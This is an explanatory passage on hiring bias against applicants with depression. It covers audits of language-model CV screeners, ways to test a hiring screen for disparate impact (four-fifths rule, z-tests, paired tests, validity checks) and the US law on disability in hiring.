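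Most of the older evidence comes from studies in which people read about an imaginary applicant and say whether they would hire them. *Systematic review of beliefs, behaviours and influencing factors associated with disclosure* (Brohan, Henderson and colleagues, 2012) covers research published between 1990 and August 2010, including ten papers that compared applicants with and without a mental health problem. In eight, people rated the applicant with the mental health problem as less employable, and the other two found no significant difference. In one of the eight, a wheelchair user was seven times more likely to be hired than someone taking medication for anxiety and depression.

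The reviewers were cautious about applying these results to real hiring. Five of the 25 studies of employers in their wider review used undergraduates to play managers. Using students may understate the problem, because in the one study that used both groups, human resources staff gave lower ratings than the students. Only one of the ten papers involved applications to real adverts, and the reviewers thought it reported too few statistics to rely on. That paper was almost certainly the Hong Kong experiment, so the biggest gap in the table deserves less weight.

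People who know they are in a study also tend to be polite. Most rating studies on wheelchair users and other people with visible disabilities found no significant difference from non-disabled applicants, and a few found higher ratings. Yet every experiment with real vacancies found that wheelchair users got fewer callbacks. For applicants with mental health conditions, Schwitter and colleagues found mostly negative ratings, even though the raters knew they were in a study. Participants apparently felt less need to hide their reluctance to hire these applicants, which fits the Dutch survey in which most managers admitted to such reluctance.

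The review by Brohan and colleagues also includes two smaller findings. Applicants who asked for different working hours received significantly lower suitability ratings, so requesting a reasonable accommodation may itself hurt an applicant's chances. Interviewers who had benchmark answers to score against made more positive hiring recommendations, which gives some support to structured assessment, as long as the benchmark measures ability to do the job.

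### The first tests of language models

The same method works on a language model and is far cheaper, because a researcher can submit thousands of matched applications without wasting any employer's time. The researcher also knows exactly what rated the applications.

The earliest result on a mental health condition comes from *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, by Kate Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington. They used a real advert for a student researcher at a large software company and the CV of a team member, a graduate student in computer science. They made a second version of the CV by adding four items that each named a disability: being a finalist for a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. In the depression version, for example, the scholarship was a depression scholarship.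 The four items made up less than 7% of the CV, and everything else was identical, so the longer CV was the better one.

The team asked GPT-4 to rank the two CVs ten times for each of six versions, then repeated the exercise with a customised GPT-4 instructed to value disability justice, diversity and inclusion. The table shows how often the CV with the extra items came first.

| Disability named in the extra items | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with written instructions |
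|---|---|---|
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| "Disability", not specified | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The instructions more than doubled the total but did not improve the result for depression. An employer who added a fairness instruction to its software and checked only the total would think it had largely solved the problem.

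Ten rankings are very few. If GPT-4 had chosen at random, a CV would have come first two times or fewer in about one in 18 sets of ten. But this CV had everything the other one had and more, so it should have come first more than half the time. The team also found that GPT-4 did not mark people down for extra awards that had nothing to do with disability. When given two identical CVs, it declared a tie in seven trials out of ten and picked a winner in the other three, so some of the variation is noise.

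GPT-4 also generated explanations for its rankings. One listed mental health advocacy among the candidate's drawbacks because it, "while commendable, may not be directly relevant" to a technical job. Another suggested that a focus on "personal challenges" could detract from the research, though the CV mentioned none. These explanations can't prove what caused a ranking, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. But a recruiter would read this kind of text beside Ruth's name and might well find it reasonable.

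### Ticking the disability box

Applicants can leave a depression charity off their CVs, but many application forms also ask whether they have a disability. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested what happens if the answer reaches a language model. The model had to choose one of three candidates with the same name, gender and race, and was told that their qualifications were similar. One candidate reported a current or past disability, one reported never having had a disability, and one preferred not to say. The study ran 102,000 samples, covering 16 occupations, with five models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2.

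All five language models chose the candidate without a disability most often in every occupation. With Llama and Mistral, candidates who declined to say whether they had a disability did better than those who disclosed one but worse than those who denied having one. With GPT-4o-mini, candidates who declined to answer did worst of all. When asked to explain a choice, Mistral wrote that the man's lack of a disability suggested he had built his career "without needing accommodations".

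The experiment's design exaggerates the effect applicants would face in practice. The model had nothing else to separate the candidates, so even a slight preference could decide every comparison, whereas real applicants differ in many other ways. Employers also have no good reason to pass answers about disability to the software that ranks applicants, though the experiment does show what could happen if one did so by mistake. It can't show how people with depression in particular would fare, because the prompt's definition of disability ranged from cancer and diabetes to mental health conditions, and the candidates didn't say which they had.

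### What models write about disabled candidates

Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, studied the language used about job candidates rather than the hiring decision. They asked six language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a conversation between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or a software engineer. The candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave a gender, a nationality or an Indian caste. The team generated 2,820 conversations and checked them for eight kinds of harm, such as doubting the candidate's competence because of a disability or valuing the candidate mainly as a token of diversity. Human annotators labelled 165 conversations, and the researchers used a version of GPT-5 to label the rest.

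At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, against 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. The second figure comes from only 60 conversations, and the definition of harm is broad. For example, a manager's remark that with the right tools such people "can be just as productive as anyone else" counts as a harm because it treats technology as a way of fixing the person. Readers may reasonably disagree about that example, and a conversation that contains it could still end in a job offer. The more useful finding for employers is that standard filters for toxic language, including those from OpenAI and Microsoft, flagged none of the conversations, so a clean result from such a filter is no evidence that a hiring tool treats disabled people fairly.

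None of the candidates had a mental health condition. The depression result is the only one in these three audits for a mental health condition on its own, and it is based on 20 rankings of one student's CV for one job.

### Whether the results still hold

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and companies have replaced their models several times since. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026) shows how much difference this can make. It reports an audit of fourteen models using 6,006 real American job adverts. For each advert, the researchers created four pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. They gave each model one candidate at a time and recorded a yes or no to a phone interview, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model.

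GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, produced a yes for white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly above the 1.6-point gap that an earlier experiment found among large American employers. Of the thirteen models released since then, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. The results for gender also shifted, from favouring men to favouring women or neither. Gao and colleagues think the likely cause is a change in the later stages of training, when developers adjust how a model responds.

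The penalty for depression may remain even though those for race and gender have gone, because developers have had the most reason to check race and gender. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards Black applicants and women in this test of names, but it favoured candidates without a disability in Kamruzzaman and Kim's test. The two tests work differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that training can remove or reverse one bias and leave another in place. In current models, the penalty for a mental health condition could be smaller than it was in GPT-4, absent or reversed, and the older audits can't show which.

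Models of similar age also differ. Of two versions of Meta's Llama released four months apart in 2024, one favoured Black-sounding names by 3 points and the other showed no clear lean. An employer therefore learns almost nothing about bias from a supplier that says its product uses "a large language model". The employer needs the model's name and version, and then a paired test of its own screening process.

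### From a model's answer to a real rejection

None of these experiments followed real applicants through a commercial hiring product. Glazko's team typed prompts adapted from recruiting websites into the ordinary ChatGPT page, and the other teams wrote their own prompts. A commercial product adds its own instructions, may remove names or other details before the model reads the CV, combines the model's rating with test scores, and applies a cut-off the employer chooses. A recruiter may then overrule the result or never review it. Each of these steps could reduce or increase any bias in the model. In the earlier example, where a recruiter reads only the top 30 of 400 applications, a slight penalty would exclude the person in 30th place but not the person in 5th.

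Correspondence studies come closer, because they record the outcome of an employer's real hiring process, whatever that process involves. Researchers could send matched applications to employers that use a particular software product and compare the callbacks, but they would still have trouble telling whether the software or the recruiter caused any difference.

Automated screening could also make the same applicants more likely to be rejected everywhere, even if each screen is no more biased than a person. Human recruiters disagree about applicants. In the first Belgian experiment, 16 employers invited only the applicant who mentioned depression and 16 invited only the other one. Suppose Ruth applies for ten jobs, with a one in five chance of an interview at each. If the ten employers judge her independently, she has an 89% chance of at least one interview. If all ten use a product that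 gives her the same score and apply the same cut-off, she gets either ten interviews or none, and her chance of getting any is 20%. Real employers fall somewhere in between, since they advertise different jobs and set up their products differently. To find out where, researchers would need to know the scores, the outcomes and the applicants' health. Employers and their suppliers have the scores and outcomes but usually, for good reason, not the health information.

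## How to test a hiring screen for disparate impact on people with mental health conditions

A hypothetical employer uses the kind of screen Ruth would face. Software scores each CV, then applicants complete a personality questionnaire and a timed game. Of 1,000 people who apply for customer-service jobs, 392 pass all three stages. The employer has every score and outcome, so it can test the screen for disparate impact on people with depression if it also knows which applicants have depression. Employers rarely know that, but the method is easier to follow if this one does.

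### Choosing whom to compare

The group tested should be people whom the screen might affect in the same way, so a single figure for all disabled applicants isn't enough. Current and past illness may also need separate figures, since a mood questionnaire is more likely to pick up current illness and a check for CV gaps is more likely to pick up past illness.

The usual comparison group is everyone else who applied for the same job in the same period. An employer may object that applicants with depression have less experience on average, and an analyst can answer by comparing people with similar experience. But such adjustments can remove the effect the analyst is looking for, as when the screen rewards unbroken work history and the analyst compares only people with equally unbroken histories.

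### The four-fifths rule

Of the 1,000 applicants, 80 have depression, and 24 of those 80 (30%) pass. Of the other 920, 368 (40%) pass. The selection ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75.

American regulators have long compared this ratio with 0.8, under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a substantially worse outcome for one group (EEOC, 2024). The invented screen's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold.

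The guidelines apply the rule only to race, sex and ethnic group, and they exclude duties towards disabled people under the Rehabilitation Act, so for depression it is a borrowed rule of thumb. The rule may soon be withdrawn for its original purpose too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw the guidelines went to the White House for review in October 2026. The arithmetic would still be useful because, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out, adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method and not a legal theory of its own.

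With a group this small, two people can change the result. If 26 of the 80 had passed instead of 24, the ratio would have been 0.81 and the screen would have met the four-fifths rule. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, urged caution about relying on the rule.

The ratio also depends on which applicants the employer counts. Suppose another ten applicants with depression gave up during the timed game and the employer left them out of its figures. Counting them lowers the pass rate to 24 in 90 and the ratio to 0.67. Suppose instead that 120 of the 920 other applicants have a different disability, such as diabetes or hearing loss, and pass at the same 40% rate as everyone else. An audit that combines them with the original 80 applicants with depression finds that 72 of 200 pass, or 36%, which raises the ratio to 0.9 and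 makes the screen look fair.

### Whether chance explains the difference

Even a fair screen will pass slightly different shares of two groups. A significance test compares the difference with the amount that chance would usually produce. For two pass rates, the formula is:

z = (difference in pass rates) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the overall pass rate, 39.2%, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, 80 and 920. The denominator is 5.7 percentage points, the typical size of a chance difference between groups like these. The actual difference is 10 points, so z is about 1.76.

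Analysts usually look for a z of at least 1.96, which would occur by chance about one time in 20. This screen's z is 1.76, and a value that high or higher would occur by chance about one time in 12. So although the screen fails the four-fifths rule, the difference is not statistically significant.

These results don't contradict each other, because the ratio measures how large the difference is and z measures how strong the evidence is. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't significant, and the agencies may then look at results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. If the pass rates stayed the same, about 1,250 applicants would bring z to 1.96, so an employer with a non-significant result at 1,000 applicants mostly needs another few months of data.

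At a very large employer, the four-fifths rule can miss a real difference. If 8,000 of 100,000 applicants have depression and pass at 38%, against 40% for the others, the ratio is 0.95, so the rule would not flag the screen. But z is about 3.5, so the difference is almost certainly real, and about 160 fewer people with depression get an interview than if they passed at 40%. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can count when they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

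A supplier's statement that its product meets the four-fifths rule may not hold for the employer's own applicants. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, point out that courts use statistical tests to examine what a practice did to real applicants, whereas developers may use them in advance as a target for the model. A developer who adjusts a model until the ratio reaches 0.81 has met the target on the developer's own data. The employer may have different applicants and may choose a different pass mark.

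### What happens when applicants don't disclose

Now suppose only 20 of the 80 applicants with depression tell the employer about it, and six of those 20 pass, the same 30% as before. The employer counts the other 60 as people without depression, so the comparison group grows to 980 and its pass rate falls slightly, to 39.4%.

The third column of figures shows a worse case, in which the 20 people who disclose are the healthier ones and nine of them pass. The screen is the same in each case and still passes 24 of the 80.

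| | Employer knows all 80 | 20 disclose, 6 pass | 20 disclose, 9 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, known depression | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Pass rate, everyone else | 40% | 39.4% | 39.1% |
| Selection ratio | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| z | 1.76 | 0.85 | 0.54, in favour of depression |

When the people who disclose are typical of the group, the ratio hardly changes but z falls by half. Chance would produce a z of 0.85 or more about two times in five, so the employer would see no reason to look further. At this rate of disclosure, the employer would need about 5,300 applicants to reach a z of 1.96, rather than 1,250. Groups of 20 also produce false alarms, because a completely fair screen with a 40% pass rate would still fail the four-fifths rule about one time in four.

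When the people who disclose are not typical, collecting more data doesn't help. In the last column, the screen appears to favour people with depression, and with 20 times as many applicants that misleading result would be statistically significant (z of about 2.4). An employer can't tell from its own records whether the people who disclosed are typical, so a reassuring result based on voluntary disclosure is weak evidence that a screen is fair. An apparent disparity still deserves attention, because undisclosed cases in the comparison group usually make a real difference look smaller.

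### Finding the stage that does the damage

Because the overall figure does not show which stage to fix, the employer can calculate a ratio for each stage, counting only the people who reached it.

| Stage | Passed, with depression | Passed, others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV score | 66 of 80 (82.5%) | 782 of 920 (85%) | 0.97 |
| Personality questionnaire | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 521 of 782 (66.6%) | 0.77 |
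| Timed game | 24 of 34 (70.6%) | 368 of 521 (70.6%) | 1.00 |
| Whole screen | 24 of 80 (30%) | 368 of 920 (40%) | 0.75 |

The three stage ratios multiply to the overall 0.75, and the questionnaire accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Its z is about 2.5, compared with 1.76 for the whole screen. The timed game removes people from both groups at about the same rate, which adds random variation and makes the difference harder to detect.

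An analyst who tests three stages has three chances of a false alarm, so the threshold should rise to about 2.4 under the simplest correction. The questionnaire's result still exceeds that threshold.

Under the guidelines' "bottom line" approach, federal agencies will usually not expect an employer to examine the parts of a hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. Checking only the whole process would be a poor practice here, because if the timed game had favoured people with depression, the overall ratio could have passed 0.8 while the questionnaire was still rejecting people for their symptoms.

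### Paired tests

Figures for each stage don't identify which item within it causes a disparity. To test a CV scorer, an employer can borrow the method of the correspondence studies and change one detail at a time. It can take 1,000 realistic CVs and copy each one, changing the dates to show a ten-month gap. Each copy must keep the same total experience, for example by starting the first job ten months earlier, or the test will also measure the effect of less experience. The employer then submits all 2,000 CVs to the software.

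| | Version with gap passes | Version with gap fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version without gap passes | 808 | 42 |
| Version without gap fails | 18 | 132 |

In 940 pairs, both versions get the same result, so those pairs provide no evidence about the gap's effect. Among the other 60, the screen passes only the version without the gap in 42 pairs and only the version with the gap in 18. If the gap made no difference, the 60 should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their total. That gives 24 ÷ √60, or about 3.1. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 500.

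Pairing makes the test far more sensitive because it compares each CV with its own copy, which removes the variation between strong and weak candidates. The pass rates are 85% without the gap and 82.6% with it, a ratio of 0.97. If the employer treated the two sets of CVs as unrelated groups, z would be only about 1.5.

The gap version may have won 18 times because a language model can give different answers to the same CV. No sensible rule rewards a gap, and a fixed formula would produce no such wins. The employer should therefore also submit identical pairs to see how often results change by themselves. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale version of this method from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, illustrated with 100 candidates, several versions of each CV and nine measures. One of the borderline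 warnings appeared on the neutral baseline version, which carried no sign of any protected characteristic. Without that control, a reader could easily have mistaken a similar warning on another version for bias.

With ten versions and nine measures, the team had 90 results to check. At the usual threshold, about four or five would look significant by chance, so they corrected for multiple comparisons. They also included candidates who didn't suit the job, to check for wrongful promotions as well as wrongful rejections. The measures sometimes disagreed. Scores and shortlists looked acceptable for every version, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave a borderline warning. Such movement matters because a few places can decide the outcome for an applicant near the cut-off.

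Using a language model to write the CVs saves work, but the model may change the candidate's apparent skills along with the signal under test. Yashwant and colleagues write the neutral CV first and add the signal in a separate step. They also recommend scoring the CVs with a model from a different family, because a model may give higher scores to writing in its own style.

The order of CVs also matters. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés and found that, when a model compared two side by side, their order significantly changed which one it chose. If the version with the gap always comes second, the test can't separate a penalty for the gap from a penalty for coming second. Running each pair in both orders avoids this, as does scoring CVs one at a time if the real product does so. The paper also found that numerical scores generally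 distinguished changes in qualifications better than pass/fail answers did, so the employer should record the score as well as the pass/fail result.

### What a paired test misses

A paired test measures only the effect of the detail the tester changed. The 1,000 pairs don't measure the effect of two short jobs or a volunteer role at a depression charity, so each needs its own set of pairs.

The test also can't show how much a CV gap affects people with depression as a group, because that depends on how many of them have one. Suppose half the applicants with depression have a gap, against 15% of the others. A gap lowers a CV's pass rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, so the 35-point difference in how common gaps are would lower the group's pass rate by about 0.8 points relative to the others. The actual difference in pass rates was 2.5 points at the CV stage and 10 over the whole screen.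 The employer should still stop penalising gaps if they have no bearing on the work, but most of the difference would remain.

Paired tests also work only where the tester can supply the input. An invented applicant can have a CV but can't have real answers to a personality questionnaire or a real reaction to a countdown clock. The tests also can't show who would have given up halfway, or who would have needed a quiet room but not known they could ask for one. The employer or supplier needs real people to test those stages.

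### Recruiting people to take the test

Timmons's proposal to pay volunteers to take the test outside any real application suits these stages. The supplier can ask them about diagnosis, treatment and current symptoms, then report results separately for people who are ill now and people like Ruth.

The supplier would need about 360 people in each group for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 30% and 40%. The 17 people in the study by Luria and colleagues were far too few to estimate a pass rate.

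The two groups of volunteers should be similar in age, education and experience, or the comparison will also reflect those differences. Even if their results differ only slightly, the gap may be larger among real applicants. Volunteers have no job at stake, so they may be less anxious during a timed test, and people in a severe episode are unlikely to sign up.

### Comparing test items with a clinical questionnaire

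An analyst can do a simpler check with only the wording of the test. The PHQ-9 is a short questionnaire on which patients rate how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Doctors commonly treat a total of 10 or more out of 27 as a sign of at least moderate depression. The analyst can compare the hiring questionnaire with the PHQ-9 and look for matching items.

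| Statement in the hiring questionnaire | Matching problem in the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|
| "I have plenty of energy" | Tiredness or little energy |
| "I find it easy to keep my mind on a task" | Trouble concentrating |
| "I am proud of what I have achieved" | Feeling like a failure |
| "I look forward to most days" | Little interest or pleasure in doing things |

An applicant with depression who answers honestly will tend to disagree with all four items. The ACLU made this kind of comparison for autism, but a full comparison requires access to the test's items, which suppliers rarely give.

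Similar wording is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since people may answer two similar questions differently. To check for overlap, volunteers can complete both the hiring test and the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. If people with high PHQ-9 totals score much lower on the hiring test, the test is partly measuring depression. Adding a work sample, such as a reply to an angry customer, makes this check stronger. If people with and without depression write equally good replies but answer "I have plenty of energy" differently, the statement is detecting illness that doesn't affect the work.

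The method suits current symptoms better than past ones. Because the PHQ-9 covers only the last two weeks, Ruth would probably get a low total, and the comparison would reveal little about how the hiring test affects people who have recovered. A hiring test that closely overlaps with the PHQ-9 may also count as a medical examination, which the ADA forbids before a job offer.

### Checking whether scores predict performance equally well

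Employers usually defend a test by saying it predicts who will do the job well. The guidelines recognise three kinds of validity study that can show this. A criterion-related study checks whether scores correlate with job performance. A content study checks whether the test contains important parts of the work, such as answering a customer's complaint in Ruth's job. A construct study checks whether the test measures a characteristic that matters in the job, such as patience.

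None of these necessarily shows that the test works equally well for people with depression. To find that out, the analyst compares the job performance of people with and without depression who got the same score. Suppose the questionnaire's pass mark is 60 and the employer has performance ratings out of 5 for staff who took it.

| Questionnaire score | Average rating, staff without depression | Average rating, staff with depression |
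|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 50–59 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 60–69 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Higher scores go with better performance to the same degree in both groups, so a supplier could truthfully report that the test is equally valid for both. But staff with depression perform better than colleagues without depression who have the same scores. Staff with depression who scored in the fifties were rated 3.6, while colleagues without depression who scored in the sixties were rated 3.4, so the pass mark of 60 would reject the better workers and accept the others.

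If people with the same score instead performed equally well whether or not they had depression, the lower scores of applicants with depression would predict somewhat weaker work, and the employer would have a much stronger case for the test. The employer would still have to consider whether an accommodation, such as a later start, would have improved the performance ratings of employees with depression.

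This is the hardest check to carry out. The employer needs ratings for people who scored below 60, and it normally rejects them. It can get these ratings by giving the test to existing staff, or by collecting scores for a year without using them. The sample is also likely to be too small. If the invented employer hired everyone who passed its screen, it would have 24 staff with depression, and at the earlier rate of disclosure it would know of six of them. That is too few for a comparison like the one in the table, so in practice a supplier would have to combine data from many employers.

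### Looking for a less excluding alternative

If a stage excludes people with depression at a higher rate, the next step is to check whether another procedure would serve the employer as well. Under the guidelines, an employer choosing between procedures that are about equally valid should use the one with less adverse impact, and a validity study should include a search for such alternatives. Under the EEOC text, evidence that is strong enough to support a pass mark may not be strong enough to support ranking people by score.

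The hypothetical employer could drop the questionnaire. If the game still passed 70.6% of those who reached it, about 47 of the 80 applicants with depression and about 552 of the 920 others would get through. The ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.97. But 599 people would pass instead of 392, and the employer may not have time to interview them all. If it raises the pass mark on the game, it has to recalculate the ratio, since a harder timed test could bring the difference back.

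A work sample might be a better replacement. Reading an angry email and writing a reply takes a few minutes and is much closer to the job than rating a statement about being happy. The employer could also keep the questionnaire but stop scoring the traits that overlap most with depression, then check whether the remaining score predicts performance any worse. If it predicts just as well, the employer has little reason to score those traits.

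### Why many bias audits leave out disability

Most suppliers' audits report selection ratios by sex and race because regulators ask for those categories. The Uniform Guidelines require records only by sex, race and ethnic group. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how to test AI hiring tools for adverse impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which doesn't cover disability. New York City's requirement for bias audits of hiring software, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, also covered only sex, race and ethnicity.

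Sex and race are also easier to test than mental health conditions, because a researcher can signal either by changing the name on a CV, and no name signals depression. The November 2026 audit by Roy and colleagues, for example, checks for bias using names associated with race, ethnicity and Indian caste. Yashwant and colleagues include a disability signal among their five characteristics, but one signal can't represent depression, deafness and epilepsy at once. An audit that covered each condition separately would need many more CVs.

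The obstacle to auditing a screen with real applicants is missing health data. A supplier that has no such data can truthfully say it found no adverse impact by disability, even though it never tested for any.

### The end of Form CC-305

Until September 2026, US federal contractors were an important exception. Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act forbids contractors to discriminate against disabled people and requires them to take positive steps to employ disabled people. Under a 2013 rule, contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to invite every applicant, before any job offer, to say whether they had a disability. The form used for this, CC-305, offered three answers: yes, now or in the past; no; and "I do not want to answer". The version issued by the OFCCP (2023), the Labor Department office that enforces section 503, listed depression, bipolar disorder,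 anxiety disorder, schizophrenia and PTSD among its examples of disabilities.

The Labor Department ended the requirement through OFCCP's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026), published on 21 August. Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 September. The White House budget office had renewed the form through 2029 only five weeks before the change, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association.

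The National Organization on Disability's *What Employers Need to Know* (2026) explains that contractors no longer have to collect disability data on applicants, referrals and hires. They also no longer have to compare their workforce with a goal of 7% disabled employees in each job group. Of the disability data, the counts of applicants and hires matter most for testing a screen, because a contractor could use them to calculate a selection ratio for disabled applicants.

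The lost data had serious weaknesses. The form recorded a single yes or no, so it couldn't separate depression from diabetes. One disabled commenter told the department that many employees with non-obvious disabilities, himself included, often chose not to disclose them, partly because of stigma. The department never pooled the answers into a national dataset for research, and it saw a contractor's figures only when it reviewed that contractor. The rule therefore removes a rough check that each contractor could run on itself.

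The department's reason is that the ADA forbids employers to ask applicants whether they are disabled, and it considers an invitation to volunteer the answer to be a question. It takes the same view of anonymous collection. Existing EEOC interpretive guidance allows questions that section 503 required, but the Labor Department refused to follow it. Privacy does support the department's position, as another commenter reported that some people with invisible conditions disclosed them only because they feared that silence would look dishonest.

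Contractors may still ask applicants about disability if they judge that the ADA allows it, but they can no longer cite a federal requirement as a defence, and the Labor Department has said the question is unlawful. Cautious contractors will probably stop asking. The OFCCP suggests that they instead review job requirements and check that their application systems are accessible. Such a review might catch a needless demand for unbroken work history, but it would be much less likely to catch a questionnaire that looks harmless and passes people with depression three-quarters as often as everyone else.

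The ADA permits employers to ask everyone about mental health conditions after a job offer, but the answers don't supply the missing applicant data. If the hypothetical employer offered jobs to all 392 people who passed and all of them answered truthfully, it would learn that 24 of them, or 6.1%, had depression. It still couldn't calculate the ratio, because it wouldn't know that 8% of applicants had depression.

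## What employment law requires of a hiring screen

Regulators developed most of the methods in the last section to test for bias by race and sex. The ADA, which covers employers with 15 or more employees, requires a different analysis because it protects each disabled applicant as an individual. An employer can check a screen against the ADA by asking four questions in order. Does any part of the screen amount to a medical examination or a question about disability before a job offer? Does a criterion screen out a disabled person? If so, is it job-related and consistent with business necessity? And did the employer offer a reasonable accommodation?

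If the answer to the first question is yes, that alone is a violation. The other three questions have to be considered together, because an employer may keep a criterion that screens out a disabled person only if it can justify the criterion and no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem.

### Medical examinations before an offer

The best-known ruling on personality tests is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, decided by the federal appeals court in Chicago in 2005. Rent-A-Center gave employees who wanted management jobs a set of tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. The company counted each person's deviations from its preferred profile and would not promote anyone with more than 12. Three brothers named Karraker exceeded the limit and sued.

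Rent-A-Center argued that it used the MMPI only to learn about personality, scored it by a vocational method and had no psychologist interpret the answers. The court still classed the test as a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and its use hurt the employment prospects of people with a mental illness. The judges reasoned, for example, that a high score on the paranoia scale doesn't prove that someone has paranoid personality disorder, but a person with the disorder would probably score high and could lose the promotion as a result.

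The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it concerned the MMPI, an unusually clinical test. Most hiring questionnaires use the five-factor model, whose developers set out to describe ordinary personality, so a supplier can fairly say that its product differs from the MMPI.

The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022) draws a similar line. A test may ask whether an applicant's friends describe her as "generally optimistic", even though the answer might have some connection with a mental health diagnosis. But it may not ask questions that are likely to elicit information about a disability, or seek information about the applicant's mental health. Many items fall between the two. "I have plenty of energy" looks like a personality question, but nine such items that closely matched the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire would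 be much harder to defend.

The rule also covers software that infers a diagnosis without asking for one. According to the EEOC, an employer breaks the law if, before making a job offer, it uses a tool that could identify an applicant's medical conditions. This would include a video product that estimated depression from slow speech. It probably wouldn't include one that scored only "warmth", although a depressed applicant might score just as poorly on both.

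An applicant can bring this kind of claim without having a disability, so she can avoid arguing over whether her depression meets the legal definition. The ban ends with the job offer, but an employer that withdraws an offer because a later medical examination suggests a disability must justify the reason as it would any other criterion that screens people out.

### When a criterion screens someone out

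The ADA itself bars an employer from using tests or other selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability" or disabled people as a class, unless the employer can justify them. The EEOC says a screen-out happens when a disability stops someone from meeting a criterion, or lowers her performance on it, and she loses a job opportunity as a result. One of its examples is a chatbot that rejects every applicant who mentions a significant gap in employment. If an applicant stopped working to get treatment, the chatbot may have screened her out because of her disability.

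A screen-out claim can succeed without group statistics because of the words "an individual." Suppose the employer from the last section improves its screen until 40% of applicants with depression pass, the same rate as everyone else, which makes the selection ratio 1.0. Of the 80 applicants with depression, 32 pass and 48 don't. One of the 48 failed only because she lost points for the months she spent in treatment. She can still bring a claim, because the success of the 32 who passed doesn't change what happened to her.

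The EEOC reasons that each disability is unique, so one person may do badly on an assessment because of a disability even if other disabled people do well. A supplier therefore can't promise that its test will never screen out a disabled applicant, even if it has removed every difference in average scores. The EEOC notes that when suppliers call a tool "bias-free", they typically mean they have taken steps against race and sex discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which doesn't cover disability.

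Courts have accepted the same reasoning. In *Gonzales v. City of New Braunfels* (1999), which involved a police officer with diabetes, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi said that an ADA claimant may show that a practice harmed him, rather than a group. The officer lost on other grounds. Courts have sometimes asked for statistics when claimants argue that a practice harms a whole class, so the pass rates from the last section can still matter.

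Instead of statistics, the applicant has to prove that her condition caused her low score and that she lost the opportunity because of that score. She must also show that she could do the essential parts of the job, with an accommodation if she needs one.

Employers are largely unable to certify a test as lawful in advance, but they can reduce the risk by testing the abilities the job requires and giving applicants a workable way to ask for an alternative.

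### Justifying the criterion

Once an applicant shows that a criterion screened her out, the employer must prove that the criterion, as it applied it, is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It must also show that no reasonable accommodation would have enabled her to meet the standard. (Safety rules have a separate defence.)

A validation study can help show that a test is job-related, but it doesn't settle whether a particular applicant could do the job with a reasonable accommodation. The EEOC gives the example of an applicant with PTSD who scores poorly on a test of ignoring distractions. The test may be valid in general and correctly predict that he would struggle at an ordinary desk in a busy office. But the employer might have to give him a quiet workstation or let him wear noise-cancelling headphones, and the test didn't measure how he would work with either. Rejecting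 him because of the score may therefore be unlawful.

The EEOC also advises employers to measure an ability directly instead of inferring it from something associated with it. If a job involves writing reports, an employer can ask the applicant for a sample report. Comparing the applicant's personality with that of the company's current report writers is riskier, because a disability may give a good writer an unusual personality profile. Under the same advice, a work sample is preferable to a questionnaire for customer-service applicants.

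### Accommodation in the test and in the job

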